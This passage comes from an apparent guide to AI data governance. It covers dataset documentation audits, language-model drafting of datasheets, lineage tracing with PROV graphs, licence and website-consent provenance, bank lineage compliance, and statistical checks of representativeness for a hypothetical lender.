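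Even in the popular cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text, against 36% for the general description and 34% for the data's structure. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) hand-coded 321 Hugging Face cards and found a similar pattern. It found at least partial content in 68% of description sections, but in only 17% of sections on dataset creation and 9% of those on considerations for use.

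Other platforms have the same gap. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, which first appeared at a 2023 conference, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories:

| Information on the download page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the dataset for | 95% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
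| How the creators collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| A list of corrections | 0% |
| What happens to older versions | 0% |

It is hard to believe that none of the 100 datasets had known errors that called for a list of corrections. Only two of the 38 datasets about people included information on whether those people had consented to the collection.

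Every dataset from OpenML and the UC Irvine repository stated its licence or terms of use, compared with 48% of those on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to whether a repository's own metadata has a place for the information. Adding fields for it therefore seems an easy way to get more of it recorded, but it doesn't ensure that the stated licence is correct.

*On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 papers from the NeurIPS datasets track, dated 2021 to 2023, with articles in journals that publish scientific datasets. About 65% of the NeurIPS papers discussed limits on how far the data generalises, compared with 8% of the journal articles, and 58% discussed social concerns, compared with 12%. The NeurIPS track adopted the datasheet guidelines, according to *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024), which may explain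 part of the difference. But the NeurIPS authors were also writing for people who planned to train models, while many of the journal authors were not.

Arda and colleagues found a similar pattern in the largest recent count. They looked for 30 Croissant fields in 602 dataset papers, mostly about popular datasets on Hugging Face. The average paper documented 19 of the fields. More than 90% of papers covered limitations and intended uses, but fewer than a quarter gave the dates of collection or explained how the authors handled missing data. People checked the entries for 102 of the papers, and the counts for the other 500 rely on a language model's reading.

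Some of those blanks are harmless. A collection of photographs, for example, may have no missing values. But collection dates apply to nearly every dataset, and they were recorded in less than a quarter of cases in both this count and the one by Rondina and colleagues. A lender that bought loan records without dates could not tell whether they came from before or after a recession.

The figure for limitations in papers is probably high, and the one on download pages low, because conference reviewers expect a paper to discuss its weaknesses, while nobody reviews the download page. "Limitations" is also a broader category than "uses to avoid". Someone choosing a dataset should therefore read the paper, if there is one, as well as the download page.

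These audits all measure whether information is present, which is easier than measuring whether it is correct or useful. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that major conferences' checklists and datasheets lack standard, quantifiable criteria for data quality, and proposes a scoring guide with ten aspects. The Hugging Face card counts are several years old, and the platform now holds over 500,000 public datasets. None of the audits covers companies' internal datasets, which include most of the data that companies reported on in the Stanford and Accenture survey.

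### Why practitioners write so little

Interviews give some idea of what private dataset records look like. Participants in the study by Heger and colleagues produced 11 distinct datasheets, only one of which had consistently detailed answers. Most participants answered the first part of each question and ignored the request to elaborate. One gave a dataset's purpose as "model training". Five gave some form of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for.

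The exercise probably led participants to give less detailed answers than they would in normal work. They received all 51 questions at once in a 15-page document, with no advice on when to answer each, and most applied them to continuously updated data, for which datasheets were not designed. However, they also knew that researchers would read their answers, which may have encouraged them to write more. The same one-line replies would satisfy a company rule that every dataset must have a completed datasheet.

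The most common obstacle is that people who document datasets get little benefit from it. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one participant said. Engineers told Chang and Custis that documentation didn't count towards their performance reviews or promotion. A start-up founder called documentation a luxury, and some consultants had clients who told them not to prioritise it. These interviewees all worked on documentation in some way, so the average engineer may be even less keen to do it.

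Finding the answers is also tedious. One data scientist had to go through several people to learn about a single feature in a dataset and wrote new code for each question about the data. Interviewees found questions about future misuse particularly hard because they could not foresee who would use their data or for what.

Heger and colleagues found that many participants didn't see what the documentation questions were for. Participants wanted documentation to tell them whether they had permission to use a dataset, and thought less about whether they should use it or what might go wrong. They needed prompting, some more than once, before they connected the questions with possible harm to people.

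Good examples of documentation are also scarce. Pushkarna and colleagues gathered 30 experts from 16 teams, who quickly produced examples of poor documentation but couldn't name an exemplary case. Training would help with this and with the confusion about purpose, but it would not give anyone more time. Managers have to provide that time by scheduling the work and counting it in performance reviews.

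### Drafts by language models

Many practitioners want software to write the documentation, and language models can now write part of it. Arda and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in the 30 Croissant fields from each of 102 papers. At least three people checked each entry against the paper. They judged the entry fully correct in 83.4% of ratings.

Incomplete entries were the main problem, accounting for 43% of the ratings that found a fault. Another 20% were for entries that belonged in a different field. Only 10% were for invented entries, or about 1.6% of all ratings. With 30 fields per dataset, that is still roughly one invented entry for every two datasets.

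The same study then scored other systems on 88 of the papers, using the corrected entries as the answer key. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.71 out of 1. This score can't be compared directly with the 83.4%, partly because the scoring gave no credit for correctly leaving a field empty. Sonnet 4.5 had drafted the entries in the answer key, which may have favoured related models. Another language model graded the longer answers, and when it disagreed with people, it was usually more lenient. Newer models may well score higher.

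Having the model read the whole paper in one pass worked best, leaving blank only 2.4% of the responsible AI fields that the paper documented. Systems that split the job into several steps missed 11% to 15%. However, *Less Is More?* (2026), which tested dataset descriptions written with progressively richer context, reports that added context can make them worse.

*MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for generating model and dataset documentation, found a systematic trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the sources. Faithfulness should usually take priority in a datasheet, because readers can ask about an empty field but have no reason to question a plausible invention about consent or missing data.

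Rearranging existing documentation is easier than drafting it. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested a tool that rearranges existing model cards, which document models rather than datasets, into a standard layout. The tool misplaced content in 1.9% of sections. A company with years of scattered wiki pages could start by rearranging those.

A drafting tool can't supply a fact that nobody wrote down. In the study by Arda and colleagues, scores fell as papers became more sparsely documented, but paper length made no measurable difference. The lender has no paper about its loan file, so if only the loan officers know why repayment is blank, a language model reading the file could at best guess.

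Gebru and colleagues also object to automation because writing the answers is supposed to make creators reconsider what they are doing. Software can fill in the counts, dates, file formats and version numbers with little loss, and will probably keep them more current than people would. The owner should still write the answers about the dataset's purpose, its known faults and the uses to avoid. A model can help by generating follow-up questions when an answer is vague.

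### Records that show documentation is routine

A team can write a good datasheet the week before an audit, so an auditor needs evidence that ordinary work leaves behind:

- An inventory of all datasets in use, with each one's owner and the date of its record's last update. Without it, an auditor can't tell whether ten good datasheets cover ten datasets or ten thousand.
- Dated drafts that show the team answering questions during collection.
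- Review comments, with the changes that followed.
- A version of the record for each version of the data, and copies of the notices that told users about corrections.
- Launch decisions, including any that managers delayed because a record was incomplete.

Launch decisions are the best evidence of whether a company enforces its documentation requirements, because it has a reason to avoid delays. Some organisations in the study by Chang and Custis required documentation before they would review a product for launch, and others made it a project deliverable or an assigned task. If launch reviewers have never sent a record back, the auditor should ask to see some of the answers they accepted.

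The inventory may have gaps, so the auditor should pick several models in use and ask for the record of every dataset behind them. The auditor can then give one record to an analyst from another team and ask which people the data leaves out. From the loan file's record alone, the analyst should be able to tell that the file has no repayment outcomes for the people the lender refused, who include 40% of group C.

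## How to trace data from its source to a model

To find out which of its models use the loan file, the hypothetical lender needs a lineage record that runs from each source to each model. Even a perfect datasheet for the file would not contain this information. Searching a lineage record is simple, but the search can miss a model if one step is missing, and the record often stops where data came from another organisation. Since 2016, supervisors have expected the largest banks to meet a standard that includes lineage. At the last published count, two of 31 banks met it in full.

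### Lineage as a graph

A lineage record forms a directed graph, meaning a set of points joined by arrows. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides standard names for the parts. The points are entities (such as files, tables and models), activities (such as merging and training) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). The arrows are the relations between them. The lender could describe its merge of the broker's file like this:

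| PROV term | What it records | The lender's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A thing with some fixed aspects | The broker's file as delivered on 3 March |
| Activity | Something that happens over time and acts on entities | The merge on 4 March |
| Agent | A party with some responsibility | The engineer who ran the merge |
| `used` | An activity's use of an entity | The merge used the broker's file |
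| `wasGeneratedBy` | An activity's production of an entity | The merge produced the combined table |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | One entity's descent from another | The combined table came from the broker's file |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | An agent's role in an activity | The engineer ran the merge |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | Delegation from one agent to another | The engineer acted for the credit data team |

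These relations record what has already happened, so each arrow points from a product back to what went into it. Tracing data from its source to a model therefore means following the arrows in reverse.

Because the definition of an entity requires "fixed aspects", a table that changes every night is a series of entities, one for each version. If the lender records only that a model used "the applications table", nobody can later tell whether the table contained the broker's rows when the model used it.

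W3C also distinguishes using a thing from deriving something from it. A painter may mix a paint but never put it on the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from it. Similarly, an engineer might load the combined table but filter out all the broker's rows before saving a training set. Under PROV, the people keeping the record decide when a derivation exists. A lender looking for affected models should assume a derivation exists until someone checks, because leaving an affected model in service is worse than spending an afternoon checking a clean one.

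PROV can also record how the lineage record itself was produced, using a structure called a bundle. An auditor could use this to check whether the engineer logged the merge on 4 March or reconstructed it a week before the audit.

### What identifiers, hashes and logs can prove

Three tools supply most of the facts in a lineage graph:

| Tool | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
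| Version identifier, such as "applications v3" | Which version someone meant to use | That the file with that label is still the same |
| Cryptographic hash | That two files are identical, byte for byte | Where the data came from, whether it is accurate, or whether a model trained on it |
| Automatic log | That a job in the logged system read and wrote certain files at a certain time | What happened outside that system |

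A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one digit of one applicant's income produces a completely different hash, and a good hash function makes it impractical to construct another file with the same hash. But saving the table in a different format also changes the hash, even if the rows stay the same. The hashes also don't show that the combined table includes data from the broker's file. They can therefore identify the points in the graph but not the arrows between them. Hashes also offer little protection against tampering if someone who can edit the data can edit the stored hash too.

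Logs can record the links between a dataset and what was made from it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a tool, MLflow2PROV, that extracts this lineage from common machine learning software with little extra work for users. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also logging human decisions, such as who approved a training run and who waived a rule for a data source. Neither kind of log would capture an analyst downloading a table to a laptop, editing it in a spreadsheet and uploading the result as a new file.

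Even with a complete log, outsiders must trust the organisation that the logged file is the one it trained on. Researchers are developing cryptographic proofs of training to remove the need for this trust, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". For example, a proof that a model was trained on exactly the file a data broker supplied would not show that the broker had the right to sell that file.

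### Tracing a withdrawn consent

Suppose the lender has two sources, two tables, three training sets and four models, with these links between them:

| Item | What it is | Recorded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The lender's own applications | None (source) |
| S2 | The broker's applications | None (source) |
| T1 | Table combining both sources | S1, S2 |
| T2 | Table of the lender's own applications | S1 |
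| D1 | Training set | T1 |
| D2 | Training set | T1 |
| D3 | Training set that no model uses yet | T2 |
| M1 and M2 | Models | D1 |
| M3 | Model | D2 |
| M4 | Model trained directly on a table | T2 |

The people in the broker's file now withdraw their consent. The lender searches the last column for S2 and finds T1. It searches for T1 and finds D1 and D2, then searches for those and finds M1, M2 and M3. No item has a model as an input, so the search ends. The lender has three models to deal with (the section on repairing, restricting and withdrawing datasets explains how), and it can leave M4 and D3 alone.

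Now suppose an engineer made D2 by copying T1 by hand, so the record has no link from T1 to D2. The same search finds only T1, D1, M1 and M2. M3 stays in service, and the search results look as complete as before.

Software can expose this gap by flagging any dataset that has no recorded inputs and hasn't been declared a source, and D2 meets both conditions. This check would miss the gap if D2 also drew on T2 and that link was recorded. D2 would then seem properly sourced, and someone would have to compare its rows with T1, or read the code that made it, to discover the missing link.

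Longer paths are also more likely to have gaps. If a record captures 95% of links and the gaps fall at random, a path of three links, like the one from S2 to M3, has an 86% chance of being complete, and a path of nine links has a 63% chance.

### Whole datasets or single records

The graph above traces whole datasets. This creates little overhead, because each job adds only a few links, however many rows it processes. An organisation can use the graph to answer questions about a whole source, such as which models to review if the broker's licence turns out to be invalid.

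If the lender records only the links between whole datasets, it can't find which training sets contain a particular applicant. To do that, the lender has to give each application an identifier and keep that identifier through every copy, merge and filter. If T1 has 10,000 rows and both D1 and D2 keep them all, those two steps need 20,000 links instead of two. Some steps also combine records. A region's average income, for example, is calculated from every applicant who lives there, so removing one applicant means recalculating the average.

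A compromise that takes little work is to add a column to T1 that gives each row's source. The lender could then find and remove all the broker's rows, and show that a training set contains none of them. Developers can also trace web datasets at a middle level, by the website each page came from.

None of these methods shows how much a record affected a model's decisions. *DebugLM* (2026) tests a related idea, which is to train a language model with tags that identify each example's dataset so that the model's behaviour can later be traced to a source. The experiments used five datasets and two models with about 8 billion parameters each. A lender answering a deletion request would still need its own row identifiers to find the applicant's record in the stored files.

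### Purchased and downloaded datasets

A buyer usually has only the seller's account of where data came from. In *How IBM is gaining operational efficiency through enhanced data provenance transparency*, Montgomery (2024) warns that data aggregators often don't explain how they collected their data, and that a third party can republish someone else's data as its own. A lender that buys loan applications from a broker, for example, should ask who first collected them and what the applicants agreed to. It should keep the answers with the contract and a hash of the delivered file.

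Free public datasets have similar problems. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine learning researchers, audited 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced each dataset back to its creators' own licence and compared it with the licence shown on three platforms:

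| Platform | No licence shown | Too permissive | "Commercial use" labels that the audit confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 67% (349 of 519) |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 38% (176 of 462) |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 89% (313 of 351) |

The "too permissive" column is easy to misread because it counts a missing licence as more permissive than a non-commercial one. On GitHub, only 58 datasets (3%) were labelled as allowing commercial use when their creators had restricted them to non-commercial or academic work. Most of the other GitHub datasets in the column had no licence label.

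The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is more useful to a company choosing data. The auditors confirmed fewer than half of the Hugging Face labels that allowed commercial use. They found no licence for the data in 164 cases and a restrictive one in 122. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

The auditors reduced the share of datasets without a known licence to about 31%, which means much of the missing information existed but had been lost in copying. This is a good reason to record a licence when the data arrives, while someone still has the original page open.

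The percentages describe a narrower sample than the total of 1,858 datasets might suggest. Experts picked 44 popular collections, and five of these supply 1,711 of the datasets, or 92%. Some datasets appear in more than one collection. The audit also counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. It is disputed whether those terms bind someone who only downloads the output.

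A larger audit followed in December 2024. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) covered 3,916 datasets and also examined the terms of the websites and models that the data came from. Measured by volume, 21% of the text had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% had a non-commercial restriction on one of its sources. For speech the figures were 26% and 78%, and for video 33% and 99%. The wording "one of its sources" suggests that a single restricted source can count against a whole dataset, so the share of the text that is itself restricted may be lower. Still, a lender that reads only the licence on a dataset's download page would miss most of these restrictions.

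### Consent on websites

Website owners signal whether they consent to automated collection in two main ways. A file called robots.txt lists the parts of the site that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should avoid. This file has no legal force of its own. The site's terms of service can set more detailed conditions, but most crawlers don't read them.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined about 14,000 websites that supplied text to three large collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample combined nearly 4,000 of the largest sites with 10,000 drawn at random from sites present in all three collections. The researchers used archived copies to track each site's rules from January 2016 to April 2024.

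In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites that completely blocked at least one major AI developer or web archive. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7%, and among the largest sites it had risen from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. The estimates for terms of service are higher but much less certain. An estimated 43% (±15 percentage points) of C4 and 53% (±30 points) of RefinedWeb came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use.

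The signals also contradict each other. About 4.5% of websites blocked crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot. A developer that checked only robots.txt would conclude that these sites allowed collection, although their owners had evidently tried to refuse it. Among C4's largest sites, those that blocked OpenAI supplied 26% of the text, while those that blocked Meta supplied 4%. A statement that a website permitted crawling is therefore of little use unless it names the crawler.

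A record of a website's restrictions on data use also needs a date. The pages in C4 date from April 2019, years before most of the restrictions that Longpre and colleagues describe, though they do not claim that the earlier lack of a restriction amounted to consent. A developer should save each site's robots.txt file and terms along with its pages, so that it can show what the rules were at the time. If it decides to honour later refusals, it will also need to trace each website's pages forward to the models trained on them.

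The audits' observations end in 2024, so they can't show how many sites or datasets restrict AI training now. The audits forecast that another 2% to 4% of the text in the three collections would come under full robots.txt restrictions by April 2025.

### Synthetic data and other companies' models

Synthetic data, which a model or other program generates, complicates a lineage graph because a model can be an input to a dataset, which then trains another model. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude 4 trained by accident on false statements generated by Claude 3, and then repeated them. Someone searching only for datasets with known errors would miss such a fault without the link from the older model.

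For synthetic data, the lender should record the generating model, its exact version, the instructions it received and the terms of use at the time. The Initiative's 2024 audit found that 15% of synthetic text datasets named ChatGPT as their source without giving a version. If a fault later emerged in one version, nobody could tell whether those datasets contained that version's output.

Models also influence data without writing any of it, for example by labelling examples or filtering out low-quality ones. Hong and colleagues distinguished 13 kinds of dependency and mapped them by hand for 15 families of foundation models. They recorded 2,778 links between 1,161 datasets, models, websites and other items, some of them up to nine steps from the finished model. The map for the OLMo 3 family has 1,357 links. OLMo's developers publish unusually detailed records, so a large map may reflect openness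 more than heavy reliance on others. The maps stop at websites, online AI services and other foundation models, so the true chains are longer.

A lender that fine-tunes another company's model can usually trace that model's sources back only one step. It can record the model's name, version and licence, and can store a hash if it downloaded the model. If it uses the model through an online service, it has no file to hash, and the provider may change the model without notice. Detailed records of the lender's own fine-tuning data do not make up for missing records of the original training. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) cites experiments in which changes to a model's original training still affected its behaviour after identical later training. The lender should mark the earlier sources as "unknown" in its graph, because an empty entry could suggest that there were none.

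### A shared standard for provenance

Companies that exchange data would save effort by describing its origins in the same way. In July 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, published a standard for doing so. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 19 members wrote it, including American Express, Pfizer and Walmart. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the standard's eight subjects: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. The standard also gives each dataset a unique identifier. It is aimed at data that businesses buy, sell and hold. Croissant, covered in the section on documentation, does a similar job for published machine learning datasets.

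The best evidence of the use of the Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards comes from IBM, which helped write them. Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, reports that over eight months of testing, the average time to clear a dataset for use fell by 58% for third-party data and 62% for IBM's own. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) acknowledges that other changes to technology and procedures contributed. IBM published no comparison that would separate the effect of the standards from that of the other changes, and faster clearance doesn't show that the records were more accurate.

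In the same case study, IBM recommended that the standard have a field to record which privacy tool was applied to the data, instead of whether the data was anonymised. A data scientist could easily get the anonymisation question wrong, because answering it requires knowledge of several legal definitions.

OASIS, a standards organisation, has taken over work on the data provenance standard and wants it to cover individual tables and columns as well as whole datasets. *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (OASIS, 2026) opened a draft to public review until 12 June 2026. *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (Bobbitt, 2026) lists eight voting members on the committee behind the draft, and the six votes in favour came from employees of Cisco, IBM and Blue Street Data. OASIS also reports that Hugging Face model cards now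 incorporate the Alliance's framework, but that doesn't show how many people fill it in.

### What happened when supervisors asked banks for lineage

Banks are a rare test case for what happens when outsiders require data lineage. In the 2007 financial crisis, many banks could not quickly add up their risks because their data was in incompatible systems. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles known as BCBS 239. The 11 that apply to banks cover governance, data systems, accuracy and reporting. The largest banks had three years to comply.

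In the latest count, from the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), national supervisors rated 31 of the world's largest banks using data from June 2022. Two banks fully complied with every principle, up from none in the previous report, and no principle was fully met by all 31. Several banks still lacked complete data lineage. *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026) still cited this count in April 2026, and reported that the average rating rose by only 0.03 on a four-point scale between 2019 and 2022.

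The two in 31 figure counts banks in full compliance, not banks with working lineage. A bank could have excellent lineage and miss full compliance because its risk reports were late. Most ratings were for full or "largely" achieved compliance, and some countries never made the principles binding. The principles cover risk data, such as total exposure to a borrower, not the training data of AI models.

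The report attributes the delays to old systems, manual processes, underfunded projects and boards that paid too little attention. These causes would still apply to AI. A Basel Committee newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), adds that lineage keeps changing and takes a lot of work to maintain. A young company that builds its data systems around logging may avoid some of this, but the hypothetical lender probably would not.

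The banks' experience also casts doubt on the Stanford and Accenture survey's figure of 46.8% for dataset documentation and traceability. It would be surprising if nearly half of a broad sample of large companies had solved a problem that well-funded banks still struggle with under supervision. The two standards differ, so the percentages aren't comparable, but outside supervisors examined the banks, and the Basel Committee suggests that more intrusive inspections may explain some of the changes in ratings.

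### A test for auditors

An auditor can test traceability by picking one model and one source and asking for the path between them. The auditor can pick the model from the software that makes live decisions and the source from the company's invoices. The auditor should not pick either from the lineage system, because the test would then leave out anything the system had missed.

For the lender, the auditor might pick M3 and the broker's file, S2. In a good answer, the lender names every step (S2 to T1, T1 to D2, D2 to M3) and gives a date, a version and a responsible person for each. The auditor then checks the links by recalculating the hash of D2, comparing it with the one in M3's training log, and asking to see the code that made D2 from T1. The auditor can also learn from how long the lender takes. If three engineers need two weeks to reconstruct the path from old emails, the lender can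 probably trace one model in an emergency but not 50.

A finding that there is no path needs more checking than a finding that there is one. The auditor should ask for all of M3's inputs, traced back until every branch ends at a declared source. If the link from T1 to D2 is missing, this trace may show D2 as a training set with no recorded source. If D2 also has a recorded link to T2, the branch will look complete, so the auditor should pick a few applicants from the broker's file who never applied to the lender directly and search for them in D2. Finding even one would show that the record is wrong.

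One failed pair shows that the lineage has a gap, but an auditor can't infer much about the other pairs from one that passes. If 20 randomly chosen pairs all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of all pairs would fail.

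## How to check whether a dataset is representative

A dataset can only be representative of a particular population, for a particular purpose. To check this, an organisation defines the people on whom it will use a system, compares the groups among them with the groups in its data, and works out whether each group has enough cases to measure the model's errors. The hypothetical lender's file holds a third as many group C records as it should. Even if the proportions were right, C's error rate would be uncertain by more than three percentage points. Outsiders often can't run the check. Only 15.5% of the AI medical devices that US regulators authorised in 2024 had a public summary giving patients' race or ethnicity (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 2025).

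### Shares, coverage and precision

A dataset can be representative by matching each group's share of the population (a miniature) or by including every relevant group (coverage). A dataset used for testing also needs enough cases from each group to measure the model's error rate for that group (precision). A dataset can meet one of these criteria but not another.

In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained models on X-rays, mostly from adults, to spot enlarged hearts. Healthy children have larger hearts relative to their chests than adults do, and among children under 11, the models raised more false alarms the younger the child was. A test set that perfectly matched the adult population would not have revealed this because it would not have covered children.

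Chasalow and Levy describe another proposal to call a dataset "user-representative" if it has equal numbers from each subgroup of users. A perfect miniature of the population would usually fail this standard. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at the 2021 NeurIPS conference. About 61% discussed coverage, 14% discussed matching the population, and 9% called their data representative without giving a reason.

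Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also measured what the choice costs. They took census records from California and drew two kinds of sample, each with about 31,000 people. One matched the state's mix of age, sex and race, and the other favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics. They then trained models on each sample to predict income. On other Californians, the miniature's squared error was about 5% lower. On the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage sample did better in 41 of the 50 places. A lender that will keep serving the same market therefore has reason to prefer a miniature, and one that is about to expand has reason to prefer coverage. (Whether better-balanced data also narrows fairness gaps is a question for the section on fairness and accountability.)

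### Choosing the population, the groups and the benchmark

The lender's reference population is the people who will apply for its loans next year. Its past borrowers are a poor substitute because they exclude everyone it refused. The general public is also a poor substitute because it includes many people who never apply for a loan.

People sometimes choose the population they would like to describe. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. Its researchers said they had looked for a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but left Muncie's Black residents out of their results. Newspapers and churches then discussed the book as a description of the whole country.

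Next, the lender has to choose groups based on characteristics that could plausibly affect the model's errors or the harm they do, because no sample can match its population on every characteristic at once. The STANDING Together recommendations for health data (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*) advise choosing groups to suit the intended use and the place. Caste, for example, affects people's health only in some countries.

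Under the recommendations, developers should also consider combinations, such as age with gender, because a model can work for women and for older people but fail older women. The number of groups grows quickly. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard got 54 from only two sexes, three age bands and nine racial categories.

The lender then needs a benchmark, a trustworthy source for each group's share of the population. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. The lender could count all its applications from the past 12 months, including the ones it refused. If it instead surveyed 400 applicants and found that 15% belonged to group C, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11.5% to 18.5%.

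A test set drawn at random from the lender's file can't serve as the benchmark. Chasalow and Levy explain that a random split makes the test data resemble the rest of the dataset, which may differ from the people the model will be used on. If the file has too few people from group C, the test set will too.

### Comparing the shares

The lender wants to train its next model on a second file. Unlike the application file in the earlier examples, this one holds only approved loans, 10,000 of them, and the lender knows whether each was repaid. It compares the file with the applicants it expects:

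| Group | Share of expected applicants | Records in the file | Share of the file | Ratio of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 7,800 | 78% | 1.30 |
| B | 25% | 1,700 | 17% | 0.68 |
| C | 15% | 500 | 5% | 0.33 |

A ratio of 1 would be a perfect match. Group C has a third as many records as it should for its share of applicants, and group A has 30% too many. No general rule sets an acceptable ratio, and the EU's requirement that some datasets be "sufficiently representative" (covered in the section on laws) doesn't specify one.

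Analysts often run a chi-square test. For each group, they take the difference between the actual and expected number of records, square it, and divide by the expected number. The lender expected 6,000, 2,500 and 1,500 records, so the three results are 540, 256 and 667, which add up to about 1,463. If the file were a random draw from the applicants, a total above 5.99 would occur less than 5% of the time.

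That rules out chance as an explanation, but nobody thought the file was a random draw. The result also depends heavily on the file's size. With 10,000 records, shares of 61.5%, 24% and 14.5% would give a total of 9.4, which is statistically significant even though the mismatch is too small to matter for most purposes. With only 30 records, the lender's very lopsided shares would give about 4.4 and pass the test.

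The total variation distance is more useful because it doesn't grow with the size of the file. It is half the sum of the differences between the shares, ignoring their signs. For the lender it is (18 + 8 + 10) ÷ 2, or 18 percentage points, so 1,800 of the 10,000 records would have to come from other groups for the shares to match. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) bases a standard score on this distance, provides free software to calculate it, and proposes using the score to compare training datasets and track them over time.

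A single score can hide which group is underrepresented. A file that was 78% A, 7% B and 15% C would also be 18 points from the population, but it would have the right share of C and far too few records from B. The lender should therefore report the ratio for each group next to any overall score.

### Counting the test cases

Matching shares doesn't guarantee enough cases to measure errors. Suppose the lender sets aside 20% of each group for testing, and the model turns out to be wrong about 10% of the time. The usual 95% margin of error is:

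1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ number of test cases)

Group A has 1,560 test cases, which gives a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. Group B has 340 and a margin of 3.2 points. Group C has only 100, so its margin is 5.9 points, and its true error rate could be between about 4% and 16%.

To get C's margin down to two points, the lender would need about 864 test cases. If it kept testing on 20% of the data, that would take some 4,320 group C records, and it has 500. Collecting a file with perfect proportions would help less than one might expect, as a comparison of three possible files of 10,000 records shows:

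| File | Distance from the population | Test cases from C | Margin for C | Margin for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's file (78%, 17%, 5%) | 18 points | 100 | 5.9 points | 1.5 points |
| A miniature (60%, 25%, 15%) | 0 points | 300 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Equal groups (a third each) | 27 points | 667 | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |

The file with equal groups matches the population less closely than the lender's lopsided file does, but it is the best of the three for measuring errors in group C. A coverage check alone would not distinguish the files, because all three include every group.

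The lender can test on each of its 500 group C records once by training five models, each with a different fifth of the data held out for testing. This cuts the margin of error to roughly 2.6 points, although that figure is a little too low because the five models share most of their training data.

Differences between groups are harder to measure than the error rates themselves. If the model is wrong about 10% of group A and 15% of group C in the original test set, the five-point gap has a margin of error of about seven points, so the lender couldn't tell whether the model really treats C worse. Some error rates also apply to only part of a group. If 10% of C's borrowers defaulted, the lender would have only ten cases to estimate how often the model wrongly approves people in C who go on to default.

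Splitting C into men and women in three age bands would leave about 17 test cases in each group. The margin formula is unreliable with so few cases. If the model made no mistakes on 17 people, the formula would give a margin of zero, although the true error rate could easily be above 10%.

Small groups also make it hard to tell which group has the lowest accuracy. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) ran repeated audits of models trained on US census survey data, leaving out any group with fewer than 25 test cases. It compared pairs of runs that used the same method and complete data and differed only in their random seed, which also determined which rows were sampled. In 58% of these comparisons, the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy differed between the two runs. An auditor who names the worst-off group after a single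 run may therefore be reporting noise, so Tomar recommends also reporting how often that group changes between runs.

### What reweighting can fix

If the lender can't collect more data, it can give some records more weight than others. Each group's weight is its share of applicants divided by its share of the file, which gives 0.77 for A, 1.47 for B and 3 for C. Each group C record then counts three times, and the weighted file has the same group shares as the applicants.

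Weighting corrects averages. If the model's error rates are 8% for group A, 10% for group B and 20% for group C, the overall error rate is 8.9% in the unweighted file and 10.3% in the weighted file. The weighted figure matches what the rate would be among the expected applicants, a larger share of whom belong to group C.

The correction makes estimates somewhat less precise. A common formula from the statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the lender, this is 10,000² ÷ 12,792, or about 7,817. The weighted file estimates an overall average about as precisely as a simple random sample of 7,817 applicants would.

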